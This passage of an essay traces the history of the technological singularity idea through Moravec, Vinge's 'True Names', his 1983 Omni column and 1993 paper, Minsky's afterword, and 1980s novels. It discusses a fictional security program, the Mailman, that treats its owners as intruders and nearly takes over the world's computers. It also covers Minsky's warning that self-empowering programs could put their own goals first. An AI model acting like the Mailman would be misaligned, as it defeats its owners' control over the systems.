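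The prediction in *Life*, whatever its source, was wrong to treat general intelligence as a single threshold that a machine would cross a few months before reaching genius. Machines surpassed people in one skill after another over half a century, so no single date marked the start of those months. Two researchers of the 1970s had noticed why progress was uneven. Moravec wrote that the hardest things to automate were those that humans do most naturally, such as seeing and hearing. Michie thought that people underrate the difficulty of moving about and handling objects because a lifetime of practice has made everyone a grandmaster at it. He pointed out that the computer that guided Apollo to the moon had a simpler job than a robot sent to the tobacconist and back, which would have to deal with blocked stairs, locked doors and the weather.

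Predictions about programs that write programs were wrong mainly in their timing. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had helped to create DENDRAL, told Darrach that computers would be able to write programs in any field in the reasonably near future, but it took about fifty years. Moravec also correctly predicted that clumsy, inefficient systems would help to improve themselves well before they were as clever as people.

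People have come to depend on machines, as some feared, but this did not require the machines to be intelligent. Banks, power grids and hospitals could not run for long without their computers, and no single person understands the software in any of them. The takeover that half of Michie's respondents worried about has not happened, but the question they answered did not specify a date by which it would.

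Moravec expected the computing power of a brain to cost as much as a pocket calculator by about 2003. He thought a brain was as powerful as a million PDP-10s, which together could carry out at most about a trillion instructions a second. A supercomputer costing about $50 million first reached a trillion operations a second in 1996, and by 2008 a graphics card that did so cost about $200, so the computing power arrived only a few years late. But nobody in 2008 knew how to make such a card think like a person, and learning turned out to need far more power than he had allowed for. One chip in a current AI data centre is about a thousand times as fast as his estimate for a brain, and companies train a single model on tens of thousands of such chips. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, had already moved the date for cheap machines with enough power to the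 2020s.

Jastrow and Moravec could have produced a better forecast by combining their figures. Jastrow wrote in 1978 that computer power grows tenfold every eight years. At that rate, closing Moravec's million-fold gap would take 48 years, until 2026. Both figures were wrong, but the errors roughly cancel because computers improved faster than Jastrow's rate and had further to go than Moravec thought.

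## Vinge's novella "True Names", 1981

Vernor Vinge began a story about limited computing power in 1979, the year *Analog* printed Moravec's argument that slow computers were holding AI back. In *True Names*, Vinge (1981) imagined a conscious program that thinks too slowly to hold a conversation, and two people whose minds expand enormously when they seize most of the world's computers. He finished the novella in January 1980. It came out the next year in a double volume with George R. R. Martin's "Nightflyers", as SFcrowsnest's *True Names And The Opening Of The Cyberscience Frontier by Vernor Vinge* notes.

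In Kelly's interview *Singular Visionary* (2010), Vinge traced the story to an evening in the late 1970s when he had dialled in to his university's computer from home. A stranger started chatting with him, and each tried to work out who the other was. Vinge finally left the conversation by claiming to be a "personality simulator". In the novella he reversed the joke by having a program pass for a person with a slow connection.

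### The Coven and the Mailman

Roger Pollack writes interactive novels in northern California. Under the name Mr. Slippery, he also belongs to the Coven, a group of hackers who meet in a castle on the Other Plane, a shared imaginary place that represents the world's computer networks. They enter it through scalp electrodes. The link carries less data than a video channel because it sends only cues, and the user's imagination fills in the rest, as a reader's does with a few words of description. The hackers call their programs spells. They hide their "true names", or real identities, because anyone who learns them can blackmail them.

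Federal agents learn Pollack's true name and force him to spy on the Mailman, another member of the Coven. For thirty years, the government has used programs to allocate money and suggest laws. Somebody has tampered with about 30 percent of the programs in the older departments, where the agents can still check. Pollack joins forces with Erythrina, one of the Coven's most skilled members, and the agents reluctantly give them access to federal computers.

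The two take over nearly all the world's connected computers. They defeat DON.MAC, a simulation of a hacker whom the Mailman has apparently murdered, but the battle cuts off communications and pushes the world into a depression. They then give the computers back. Ten weeks later, a friend warns Pollack that something like the Mailman is still active. Pollack suspects Erythrina and sets out for her flat in Providence with a pistol.

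### A machine that thinks too slowly

The Mailman communicates only through an old-fashioned teleprinter in the castle, and his answers take between an hour and a week. The hackers first take him for an amateur with poor equipment. Erythrina then suggests that he is at least half an hour away at the speed of light. That is about 3.6 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and would fit an asteroid on the far side of the Sun. She thinks he may be an alien. She reasons that interstellar war would be ruinously expensive, but a small crew with thousands of years' experience of data systems could take over a young computer civilization from inside. She and Pollack search five years of signals from space probes and find no sign of him.

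In the last scene, Erythrina explains that the Mailman was a program. About ten years earlier, a team at the US National Security Agency had tried to automate the protection of computer systems. They wrote a small core program, or kernel, that would run in a large network and gradually become more powerful and aware without supervision. Their managers cancelled the project, partly because the program was slow and expensive, but Erythrina thinks somebody carelessly left a copy behind.

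The kernel needed hours of computing to produce a few seconds of awareness. Erythrina estimates that it had been conscious for only fifteen or twenty hours in several years. If "several" means three, each hour of computing produced two or three seconds of awareness, and a reply that a person could think of in a minute would have taken the kernel about a day.

I. J. Good had expected electronic minds to be far faster than human ones. Most readers would expect the same, so they are unlikely to suspect that the Mailman, the slowest character, is a machine. Vinge also gave the Mailman quick but unconscious helpers. One of them, DON.MAC, can fight and talk at full speed, and Erythrina eventually recognizes him as a simulator because he lacks imagination.

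Because of the delay, Vinge also had to write very little of what the Mailman says. The reader sees only one of his messages, about sixty words of threats that end with "SUCKER". Nothing in it suggests greater than human intelligence, and Erythrina says that the program never became as aware as she and Pollack did. The program's superhuman power came from the number of computers it controlled.

The Mailman has a clear motive, unlike the imprisoned machine in Vinge's 1993 essay. According to Erythrina, he was "only doing what he had been designed to do". He was protecting the system from everyone, including its owners. A security program with no ambition or resentment could come to treat its operators as intruders.

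The trick depends on when the story takes place. By the estimate above, the Mailman would need to run about 1,500 times faster to talk normally. If computers doubled in speed every two years, reaching that speed would take about 21 years.

### Two people with the world's computers

Abbate points out in *True Risks?* that scarce computing power also explains why the government lets two criminals, Pollack and Erythrina, into its systems. They need far more computing power than any hacker could steal unnoticed. At first they use it only to search faster. Then they connect themselves to so much data that ten million telephone calls and all the video on the continent overwhelm Pollack. Erythrina tells him to use the processors as well as the inputs. He learns to let the computers sort the data before it reaches him, much as parts of the brain process what the eyes take in. Vinge then compares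 Pollack's old self to "an insect wandering in the cathedral his mind had become".

Vinge conveys the size of this mind mostly through what it notices and how fast it acts. Pollack is aware of every cheque anyone cashes. Using a small part of his attention, he redirects helicopters on their way to bomb his house, and he considers two or three seconds plenty of time to stop an orbiting laser. When he and Erythrina search half a century of military and diplomatic messages, Vinge tells the reader what they find but not how they recognize it.

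Vinge returns to a human scale for the fighting, comparing the combatants to wrestlers and cats and having them talk in ordinary English. The aim of the battle is always clear, because Pollack doesn't want the laser to hit his house, although The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the novella "intermittently tangled". DON.MAC is stronger than either Pollack or his ally alone, which gives a nearly all-powerful hero a credible opponent, something Campbell had expected to be a problem.

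Once the battle is over, there is much less narration. It lists ocean currents and radiation belts that Pollack can now sense, gives "gods" as the only valid word for the pair, and covers their "last glorious minute" in a single sentence. Back in his own head, Pollack can barely remember what he was. He feels like a fish trying to imagine the feelings of a man in an aeroplane. This conveniently excuses the narrator from describing the experience, but it is also believable, since an ordinary brain would have no room for the memories.

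The enlarged minds are less convincing when they have to make a decision, because any decent person could have reached the same conclusion without a planet's computers. Erythrina runs simulations and finds that to rule the world they would have to destroy at least four major cities and set up a secret police. They agree that they would be worse than the existing government.

Pollack and Erythrina make their biggest mistake deep in the military network, where they find hundreds of trillions of bytes of code that makes no sense even to them, and scramble it. The code was the mind of the Mailman, the first conscious machine. Erythrina guesses this at the time and studies what is left, but Pollack doesn't realize what he has helped to destroy.

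### Why the story stops in Providence

Erythrina turns out to be Debby Charteris, an old woman who started work as a keypunch operator and has had a stroke. Her attention wanders, but on the Other Plane a program keeps a backup of the last thirty seconds and reloads her short-term memory when it detects a lapse. If the lapse is serious, the program can take her place for several seconds. Pollack had noticed the pauses and blamed the satellite link.

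Charteris has also adapted the Mailman's kernel to hold a human personality, and she transfers a little more of herself each time she connects. She says she will still exist when her body dies, though she will be as slow as the Mailman until she designs faster processors.

Charteris's survival is less certain than she thinks. In Moravec's thought experiment, the robot surgeon replaces the brain piece by piece, but Charteris's brain goes on working beside the kernel. The program might therefore remember being her while the woman in the flat died. Abbate calls the result "a virtual clone", which leaves that possibility open.

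Charteris takes comfort from Bertrand Russell, who hoped in old age to spread his interests so widely through the world that he would barely notice his own death. Vinge later used a similar image to opposite effect when he told Kelly to imagine a thimbleful of indigo dye tipped into a bathtub, then a swimming pool, and finally the Atlantic. He said a person who kept growing for millions of years would be just as diluted, which was "beginning to sound like death again".

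Pollack decides to trust Erythrina because he reached Providence alive and she has told him the truth when she could have hidden it. A patient tyrant might have behaved the same way, as Pollack half realizes on the way up to her flat. But he has known her for more than a year, and she has already given up absolute power once. He thinks every civilization must go through a few years or decades when its future depends on the goodwill of one or two individuals, and he is glad that this time it depends on hers.

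The story ends a few lines later. Vinge could narrate the battle because Pollack's mind was enlarged only briefly before he came back, but Charteris won't return. If Pollack stays as he is, he can report only what she chooses to tell him, very slowly. If he follows her, Vinge has to write permanently from inside a state he had covered in one sentence. Pollack expects that everyone will eventually own as much computing power as the whole planet has now, so a sequel would then have no ordinary people in it. The story's last words jump ahead by millennia.

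### Minsky on symbols, selves and goals

Marvin Minsky gave a speech about the novella at a science-fiction awards banquet, which led to an invitation to write an afterword for the 1984 edition. Abbate dates the afterword to 1983, but it mentions Apple's Macintosh, which went on sale in January 1984, and Minsky's variant text, *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (1984), is dated October 1 of that year. The afterword therefore came too late to influence Vinge's essay in *Omni*.

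Most of Minsky's afterword is about how people use things they don't understand. A picture of a door on a screen shows that you can go through it, but nothing about the program behind it. Minsky thought the conscious mind works the same way. To turn a corner while walking, you first tip your body towards the inside of the turn, begin to fall, and catch yourself on the next step. Hundreds of muscles, bones and joints are involved, but all you think is "go that way". He suspected that the brain contains perhaps a hundred kinds of computer, which work too differently to understand each other and can only trigger each other with simple signals. He saw Vinge's hackers, with their spells, as a realistic picture of everyday thought.

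Minsky used this to answer people who are sure they are not machines because they don't feel like machines. If they aren't machines, they don't know how it feels to be one, and if they are, thinking doesn't tell them how their thinking works, any more than driving a car tells them how the engine works. This is a good reply to an argument from introspection, but it doesn't show that Charteris would survive in her kernel. Minsky raised that question too, but answered only that a simulated life could be very much like a real one.

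Minsky also predicted that people would stop writing detailed instructions for computers. They would express what they wanted in words, gestures or examples, and large programs would write the code. Programmers now work with AI in much this way. He warned of three dangers:

- People may deceive themselves about what they want. They assume that they have clear wishes and only need to express them better, when in fact their wishes are mixed.
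- The more freedom a servant has to choose its methods, the more ways there are for a request to go wrong. Minsky's examples include W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death.
- People may build programs that pursue goals and also make themselves more and more powerful. "The slightest accident of careless design" could then lead such a program to put its own goals first.

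Minsky had denied the quotations in *Life*, but these warnings are certainly his. The third goes further than anything that happens in the novella. He listed the Mailman under it as a machine with motives of its own, but by Erythrina's account the Mailman was carrying out its assignment, so it fits the second danger better. Lem's economic machine also fits the second.

### The novella beside Vinge's earlier stories

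Vinge had already tried several ways of writing about minds and technologies beyond human understanding. In two earlier stories, the reader sees them only from the outside. According to Olson's *Singularity*, humans in "Original Sin" (1972) use a device that looks like a pile of cloth with sparkling light in it. They fold it and things happen, but Vinge never explains how. The police on that planet can give fugitives runs of bad luck without knowing their exact location. "The Peddler's Apprentice", written with Joan D. Vinge, shows advanced technology through the eyes of a primitive, according to The Alexandrian.

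"True Names" shows the reader an amplified human mind from the inside. Pollack gains senses and processing power as well as memory, whereas Norman, the chimpanzee in "Bookworm, Run!", had gained mostly memory. Campbell had told Vinge that nobody could write a story about an amplified human, and Vinge came close by making the amplification brief.

The novella makes the unpredictability claim, but mainly about one man, who can't understand what he knew a few weeks earlier. It presents displacement as a danger when the Mailman nearly takes control of the world. Charteris says the government's world is ending, but she expects it to be replaced by enlarged humans, eventually including most of the human race. Vinge did not make the acceleration claim. Pollack notes that processors keep getting faster and memories larger, but steady progress of this kind need not accelerate.

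The novella also lacks the self-improvement claim. Vinge defined the singularity by self-improvement when Kelly interviewed him in 1995, but no mind in "True Names" designs a smarter one. The Mailman grows by spreading through more and faster computers, and Pollack and Charteris grow by taking computers over. Only Charteris's passing remark about designing faster processors points towards a mind that improves itself.

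## The 1982 panel and the 1983 Omni essay

In August 1982, the year after "True Names" came out, Vinge sat on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), at Carnegie-Mellon University in Pittsburgh. By his account, he first used the word "singularity" there for the moment when technology produces minds greater than ours. He used it in print in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*.

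### Vinge's account of the panel

Vinge described the panel in a 2001 interview with *Locus*, excerpted in the online *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*. He said it occurred to him during the discussion that if people ever built a machine with human-level intelligence, things would very soon be very different, and "since the creative impetus would not be from us", the result would be in some sense unknowable. Two years later he told Blaschke which conference the panel was part of.

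The argument Vinge remembered making on the panel was about who would be doing the inventing. It differs slightly from General Pederson's argument in "Bookworm, Run!" that people can't outthink something smarter than they are. The panel argument is a weaker reason to expect an unknowable future. A company's rivals don't do its inventing, yet they can often guess roughly what it will build because they have similar tools and customers. The argument works only if the machine's ideas would be much better than ours or very different.

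Vinge gave both accounts about twenty years after the event and did not name the other speakers in either. AAAI's magazine was a natural place for a report, but its December issue, *Vol. 3 No. 4* (AAAI, 1982), has nothing on the panel. The magazine did cover a panel from the 1984 conference, in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985).

The only evidence for what Vinge said at the conference is his own recollection, though there is no particular reason to doubt it. His column appeared in a January issue, so he must have written it in 1982, probably within a few months of the conference.

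### A guest column in *Omni*

Bob Guccione, the publisher of *Penthouse*, founded *Omni* in 1978 as a glossy popular-science magazine. Its circulation at times exceeded a million, according to the SF Encyclopedia entry on *Omni*. Its articles ranged from demanding science to parapsychology, and many were about the future of space travel, medicine and artificial intelligence. It printed only two or three stories an issue, but science fiction writers regarded it highly because it paid the best rates in the genre. William Gibson introduced the word "cyberspace" there in July 1982, six months before Vinge's column.

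Outside contributors often wrote the magazine's editorial, "First Word". They included the physicist Gerard O'Neill (July 1980), known for his plans for space colonies; Edwin Kintner (May 1982), who had run the US government's fusion programme; and George Keyworth (June 1984), President Reagan's science adviser. Minsky wrote it in April 1983, three months after Vinge. Vinge called his own contribution an "OpEd piece" in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*. The format suited a short, bold opinion better than a documented argument.

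British readers probably saw the column too. The British edition had often carried a different "First Word", but according to SF Encyclopedia, its contents matched the American edition's again from late 1982.

### From greater minds to a future nobody can write about

Vinge introduced the term in a short passage on page 10. He predicted that "we will soon create intelligences greater than our own" and that history will then have reached "a kind of singularity", a change as "impenetrable" as the tangled space-time at the centre of a black hole. The world, he wrote, will then pass far beyond human understanding.

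This is the unpredictability claim, and Vinge attributed the unpredictability only to the greater minds. His claim doesn't require them to design still greater minds, as Good's machine does, or require population or computing power to follow a particular curve. Evidence about growth rates therefore can't refute it directly.

But Vinge's conclusion depends on how much greater the new minds are. If they were only slightly cleverer than the best scientists, their work would surprise people about as much as a brilliant colleague's does, and most of it would make sense once somebody explained it. Vinge needed either a large gap from the start, or something like Good's intelligence explosion to widen it, to get from "greater than our own" to "far beyond our understanding".

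Vinge believed that the singularity "already haunts a number of science-fiction writers", because it rules out realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future. Even at a tenth of the speed of light, a ship would need more than forty years to reach the nearest star, and in 1983 nobody was close to building such a ship. If greater-than-human minds come first, they will decide what happens among the stars. Ten years later, Vinge thought that "even interplanetary" empires by then belonged to the post-human era.

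Vinge ends the passage by remarking that to set a story more than a century ahead, "one needs a nuclear war in between" so that the world remains intelligible. This roughly indicates what he meant by "soon". If he had thought minds greater than ours might be two centuries away, he would not have needed a war to set a story in 2100.

The war is there to delay the technology, as it does in some novels of the mid-1980s. Vinge explained to Blaschke that a big enough disaster sends people back to a lower technological level, which lets an author describe a mixture of old and new technology. This helps explain the odd condition about progress, since progress threatens to make the world unintelligible. He seems to have meant that the survivors should recover far enough to have an interesting future, but not so far that they build minds greater than their own.

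Such a disaster would have to destroy not only computers but also the factories that make them and much of the knowledge needed to rebuild those factories. If computing power doubles every two years, losing 99.9 percent of it delays progress by only about twenty years, because ten doublings multiply what is left by about a thousand. A delay of a century means losing fifty doublings, a factor of about a million billion, and no war could do that by destroying computers alone.

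The story would also need the war to leave survivors. Jonathan Schell argued in his 1982 bestseller *The Fate of the Earth* that a nuclear war might cause human extinction. In the notes for his 2007 talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge recalled that book and the later claims about nuclear winter, and said he was sceptical of both. But he did not dismiss the danger. He thought the effects of an all-out exchange were very uncertain, and that military planners kept raising the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

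### The centre of a black hole and its horizon

The black hole in Vinge's comparison comes from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. As an object falls towards the centre of the simplest kind of black hole, the force stretching it grows eightfold every time the remaining distance halves. At the centre, the calculated force is infinite. Physicists take this as a sign that the theory no longer applies, and they call such a place a singularity.

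The horizon is further out, about three kilometres from the centre if the black hole is as heavy as the Sun. Nothing inside it can get out, not even light, so nobody outside can see in. But the equations still work at the horizon, so a physicist can calculate what would happen to a traveller who crossed it. At the black hole in the middle of our galaxy, which is about four million times as heavy as the Sun, the traveller would feel nothing unusual at the crossing and reach the centre about a minute later.

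Vinge compared the future to the centre of a black hole, but "impenetrable" sounds more like the horizon, as do some of his later remarks. He told Blaschke that the world afterwards would be unknowable "to people on our side of the singularity", and in a 1995 *Wired* interview excerpted by Elon University he called things "completely unknowable beyond that point". In general relativity, events continue out of sight beyond the horizon, but there is nothing beyond the centre of a simple black hole because the path of anything that reaches it ends there. An entry on LessWrong puts Vinge in the "Event Horizon School" of thought about the singularity.

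"Horizon" suits the picture, but Vinge's argument depends on the comparison to a singularity. A horizon keeps people ignorant by blocking signals, whereas forecasters never receive signals from the future and rely on models instead. Vinge expected those models to fail. According to the LessWrong entry, he argued that human minds have produced all technological progress so far, and that you have to be at least as smart as an agent to predict what it will do. A model based on what human inventors have done would then stop working once something smarter took over the inventing, much as general relativity stops working at the centre of a black hole.

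The two barriers also differ in what could overcome them. Most physicists expect a better theory, combining gravity with quantum mechanics, to describe what happens at the centre. Similarly, a greater mind might foresee a future that we can't. But if general relativity is right about horizons, no amount of intelligence would get a signal out through one. Vinge's barrier comes from the limits of human thought, so the centre is the better comparison, even though it has no far side.

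The comparison is exaggerated in one respect. General relativity gives no usable answer at the centre of a black hole, but a forecaster facing a greater mind would still have some models that don't depend on who does the inventing. For example, if physicists are right about the speed of light, no machine will send a message to the nearest star in less than four years. This limits what a greater mind could do, but is little help in predicting what it would choose to do.

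Vinge was not strict about the details of the analogy. In the USENIX talk in April 2005, he listed "a place where the rules profoundly change" under the mathematical meaning of "singularity", but in his *Accelerating Change* talk that September he listed it under the physical meaning. Smart also mixed the two meanings in *What is the Singularity?* (2001). He traced Vinge's term to the idea of a mathematical singularity, where existing models are no longer valid, but gave the inside of a black hole as his example.

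### What the 1993 paper added

Vinge told *Locus* that when NASA invited him to speak, he wrote an essay in which he "also tried to look at precursors". This brought von Neumann and Good into his published case for the singularity. In the NASA essay he also listed several ways greater minds might arise and gave a range of dates, whereas in the *Omni* passage he had written only "soon".

Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that only runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in kind. This repairs a weakness in the 1983 claim, because speed alone would not make a mind's reasoning impossible to follow. Only strong superhumanity would put the world beyond our understanding in principle, and Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like.

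In the paper, Vinge considered whether builders could make such a mind safe by giving it rules, as Isaac Asimov did with the robots in his stories. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. He used the same argument against banning the technology, and it has the same limit. It shows that builders would be tempted to drop the rules, but some might still keep them, and a less able machine might be good enough for its owners.

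Vinge thought the outcome could be "pretty bad". Human extinction was one possibility, and he suspected it might not be the most frightening. Greater minds might use minds at our level for many purposes, as people use animals. Some of these lesser minds might run small devices or serve as components of a larger mind, with a narrow devotion to their work that would put a person in a mental hospital. Vinge also paraphrased a "Meta-Golden Rule" that Good had proposed: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge found the rule wonderful but hard to justify, since it isn't clear what the stronger party would gain by obeying it.

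Vinge also listed signs to expect as the singularity approached. Machines would take over jobs at higher and higher levels, until only a small and shrinking elite did truly productive work. Radical ideas would also spread faster. When he began writing, his ideas seemed to take decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 he put the delay at about eighteen months. He added that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older.

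### The earliest citation and the early response

The singularity took much longer than eighteen months to catch on. The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* gives the *Omni* column as its earliest quotation for the word in this sense, and its next quotation is from 1989. When the editors last revised the entry, in November 2023, they were still asking for examples from before 1983. Vinge called the column "my first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Socrates (2012) published a scan of the page in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* and presented it as the first use of the term in its present technological context.

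Ulam had applied the word "singularity" to technology 25 years earlier, so whether the column was first depends on the definition. The dictionary defines the singularity as the point at which technological innovation radically transforms society, and especially the point at which artificial intelligence outpaces human intelligence. Ulam's sentence fits the general part of this definition but not the part about artificial intelligence, and Vinge made the same distinction in the *Locus* interview.

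In 1983, therefore, Vinge's new step was to apply the word "singularity" to superhuman intelligence. Good had already described superhuman minds without using the word, and Lukasiewicz had doubted that people could predict what such minds would do. Vinge's step was a small discovery, but he gave the idea a short name and a vivid image, and he made unpredictability its main feature rather than an aside. The name wasn't quite settled in *Omni*, where he wrote of "a kind of singularity", but by 1993 it had become "the Singularity".

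The word soon began to lose the meaning Vinge had given it. The dictionary's 1989 quotation, from Marc Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction" in *Analog*, describes Singularity as a time "envisioned by Vernor and Vinge", as if he were two people. It defines Singularity by a rate of change so great that the effort to keep up will overwhelm us. This is the acceleration claim, with no mention of greater minds. The Long Now Foundation's introduction to Vinge's 2007 talk credits him with the black-hole metaphor but applies it to accelerating technology. By 1994 the word was familiar enough for a writer in *Science Fiction Eye* to mock the people who used it, describing them as suffering from an illness and thinking it pointless to work in "doomed" industries such as microelectronics.

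The gap between 1983 and 1989 is only weak evidence that people ignored the column, because volunteers sent the dictionary many of its quotations and may have missed some. But Smart also estimated in 2001 that only a few tens of thousands of people had come across the idea, mostly on the web. If *Omni* sold a million copies and one buyer in ten read page 10, Vinge had 100,000 readers in January 1983 alone. Either Smart's estimate was too low, or most of those readers had forgotten the column.

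Many AI researchers soon had a different worry, that expectations of AI were already too high and that this would end in disaster. On a panel at AAAI's 1984 conference, McDermott and colleagues discussed this "deep unease" among people who had been in the field for more than about four years.

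## Novels of the mid-1980s in which humanity disappears

*Analog* serialised Vinge's novel *The Peace War*, in which technical progress has almost stopped, from May to August 1984. Vinge wrote in 1993 that hard science fiction writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future", and halting progress was one way to set a story before that wall. In the sequel, *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), he moved his characters past it without letting them see what happened in between. Greg Bear described the change itself in "Blood Music", and Michael Swanwick set *Vacuum Flowers* among people who live near the result.

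### A world held back for fifty years

*The Peace War* takes place in 2048. In 1997, scientists at a Californian laboratory invented the "bobble", a mirrored sphere that nothing can enter or leave. The people in charge enclosed armies and governments in bobbles and set themselves up as the Peace Authority. New diseases killed much of the population, and Olson describes the survivors as mostly poor, uneducated and oppressed. Only a few scattered hackers have kept improving computers. People travel on horseback, but the electronics are better than those of the real world in 1984.

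Then the oldest bobbles burst, and the soldiers inside have not aged since 1997, because time stops inside a bobble. The Authority had assumed it was burying its enemies. A boy with a genius for mathematics works out how to control how long a bobble lasts and how to make one with portable equipment. The hackers use his discovery to overthrow the Authority.

The disaster killed most of humanity and gave Vinge a future he could describe, but it is less clear that it would have delayed the singularity long enough. The sequel puts humanity's disappearance in the early twenty-third century, some two hundred years after the dates he gave in his NASA paper, and the Authority's rule accounts for only about fifty of those years. In the interview with Lightspeed, Vinge was optimistic about how fast survivors of a collapse could rebuild, because they would know what was possible and could get metal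 from ruined cities, which would be richer sources than most natural ores. He had come to agree with the novelist David Weber that parts of the Earth could be back at a nineteenth-century level within one lifetime. The real world took about a century to get from that level to the computers of the 1980s, and the hackers in the novel never lost those computers.

The Authority can enforce its ban on dangerous technology for so long because it alone can make bobbles and therefore has no competitors. Once someone else can make them, it falls quickly, which is consistent with Vinge's later argument against bans.

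### Asleep through the event

*Marooned in Realtime* mostly takes place fifty million years later. After the Authority fell, people used bobbles for storage, for safety and as one-way time machines. Anyone who wanted to see the year 2300 could set a bobble for the right number of years and seem to arrive immediately. Criminals also used bobbles to get rid of people, including Wil Brierson, a policeman whose son later wrote novels that portrayed him as a great detective. Everybody born after Brierson therefore expects him to be one, which Walton (2009) enjoys in *Murder in deep time*.

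All the travellers who come out after the middle of the twenty-third century find the Earth empty. Two of the best equipped, Marta and Yelen Korolev, collect about 300 people over millions of years by waiting in stasis for the longest-lasting bobbles to burst. The Korolevs want enough settlers to restart civilization, and Olson says that they mean to reach the singularity again "and this time not miss it". Growing by 2 percent a year, 300 people would need about 860 years to become eight billion.

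During one of the group's jumps forward, somebody sabotages the equipment and strands Marta outside. She lives out her life alone among animals no human has seen before, and dies before the others emerge. Yelen asks Brierson to find the saboteur. His best evidence is Marta's diary, which Walton considers the reason to reread the book. But Publishers Weekly's review of *Marooned in Realtime* called the detective plot "a bust" because only a few of the characters are more than stick figures.

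Stasis solves Vinge's problem. Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* describes the solution as splitting the world up in time, whereas Vinge's later novels split it up in space. Nobody in the settlement saw what happened, because they were all in stasis at the time, and everyone who did see it is gone.

### What the settlers think happened

The settlers call the disappearance the Extinction and argue about it constantly. Raulerson (2013), in the *Introduction* to *Singularities*, lists alien invasion, ecological collapse and nuclear war among their theories, and thinks Vinge dismisses each of them. One settler believes he slept through the Second Coming.

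There is little physical evidence of why humanity disappeared. According to Ramshackle Vampire's *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), the first travellers to emerge found the cities abandoned and in ruins, which would fit almost any explanation. By the time of the main story, even the ruins have gone.

War is a more plausible explanation than Raulerson allows. Tunç Blumenthal, the last person to leave normal time, went into stasis in 2210. A reviewer on Goodreads recalls that he worked for a small family firm that made antimatter at the Sun "by the kiloton". Combining a thousand tonnes of antimatter with ordinary matter would release as much energy as 43 million megatons of TNT, more than a thousand times the yield of all the nuclear weapons that existed in 1986. If small firms handled such quantities, a war or even an accident could have been far worse than anything people feared in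 the 1980s. But a civilization with factories at the Sun had people in many places, and a war would have had to kill all of them to explain the disappearance.

The spread of people into space also counts against an ecological collapse, since those who lived there did not depend on the Earth's forests and oceans. The rich wildlife of the far future is weaker evidence against a collapse than it seems, because life recovered from the disaster that killed the dinosaurs in much less than fifty million years and could have recovered from this one too.

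Alien attackers could have hunted people down everywhere, but they would then have had to leave an attractive planet alone for fifty million years. In the novel, Earth has become as silent as the sky, and Vinge saw a connection between the two puzzles. He told Blaschke that Fermi's paradox, the question of why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations, was almost "the dual" of wondering about the singularity. The paradox concerns distant space rather than the future.

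Blumenthal and the star explorer Della Lu have another theory, set out in a speech that Raulerson quotes at length. For two thousand years almost every measure of progress grew exponentially, and people who extrapolated the curves made predictions that seemed absurd but came true, such as men on the Moon. By 2200 people could raise human intelligence, which is "the basis of all progress". By the middle of that century they could probably have achieved any goal that could be stated without contradiction, and fifty years later the settlers would not have been able to understand their goals. The speaker therefore rejects the name Extinction and calls the event a Singularity, "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". The speech appeared in print three years before the second quotation in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*, so the word was less neglected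 in the 1980s than the dictionary suggests.

The best evidence for this theory comes from the travellers, who left at different dates and brought their equipment with them. A reader commenting on Walton's essay remembered two couples who went into stasis a few months apart. The first had spent their life savings on the best technology available, but the second, who had packed as if for a weekend's camping, had far better equipment. Ramshackle Vampire also mentions one group of slightly enhanced people that was distilling antimatter from the Sun and building a time machine, and another, only two years later, that found such projects boring.

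This shows that progress was very fast just before the end, but not what the end was, since fast progress also produces better weapons. Nothing in the ruins could count against the theory, because people with unlimited abilities who left for reasons nobody can understand might have left behind anything or nothing. The theory also requires everybody to have gone, because a single village that refused to join in could have had millions of descendants by the time the first travellers woke, or at least have left graves.

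### Why Vinge did not answer the question

Readers disagree about how open the ending is. Raulerson treats transcendence as the only explanation left. Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, agrees, but he follows Raulerson's account so closely that he adds hardly any independent support. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says more cautiously that the novel implies transcendence. Ramshackle Vampire thinks Vinge favoured Lu and Blumenthal's theory without ever saying so, while Olson stresses that nobody finds out what happened and admires Vinge for leaving the question open.

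Vinge's comments favour Lu and Blumenthal's explanation. In 3:AM's *Time will tell*, he named *Marooned in Realtime* as one of his stories about intelligence amplification, which would make little sense if aliens had killed everyone. He probably had an answer in mind, but he had good reason not to confirm it. That would have required a character who knew what the vanished people had become, either by being one of them or by understanding them. Campbell's advice was to keep such minds offstage, and Vinge did so with a whole species.

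Vinge also gave the reader a mystery that can be solved. Brierson can work out who killed Marta because the murderer is human and has motives another human can guess, but the same methods don't explain the disappearance. This illustrates unpredictability better than the speech does, because the reader watches a competent detective solve one problem and fail at the other.

Ramshackle Vampire compares the book with Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953), in which humanity's children merge into something greater and leave the Earth. Clarke ended his novel there, whereas Vinge used the departure as the start of an adventure story. Vinge seems to have been happy with the result, since he recommended this book when SFmag asked where a new reader should begin with his work. Walton (2011), in *A finite future*, called the singularity "completely kooky", but thought that believing in it had forced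 Vinge to invent better settings, because he had to find a new way to avoid it every time he wanted people in spaceships.

### Intelligent cells in "Blood Music"

Greg Bear published the story "Blood Music" in *Analog* in June 1983, five months after Vinge's column in *Omni*, and expanded the story into a novel in 1985. Its central character, a researcher named Vergil Ulam, shares his surname with the mathematician who reported von Neumann's remark, though this may be a coincidence.

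Ulam wants to build computers out of living cells, using their DNA to store and process information. According to Kirkus Reviews, his bacteria become as intelligent as mice. When his employer orders him to stop, he injects himself with altered cells from his own blood to save the work. The cells multiply, learn from each other, and together become more intelligent than he is. At first they improve his health and eyesight, and then they discover that there is a world outside his body.

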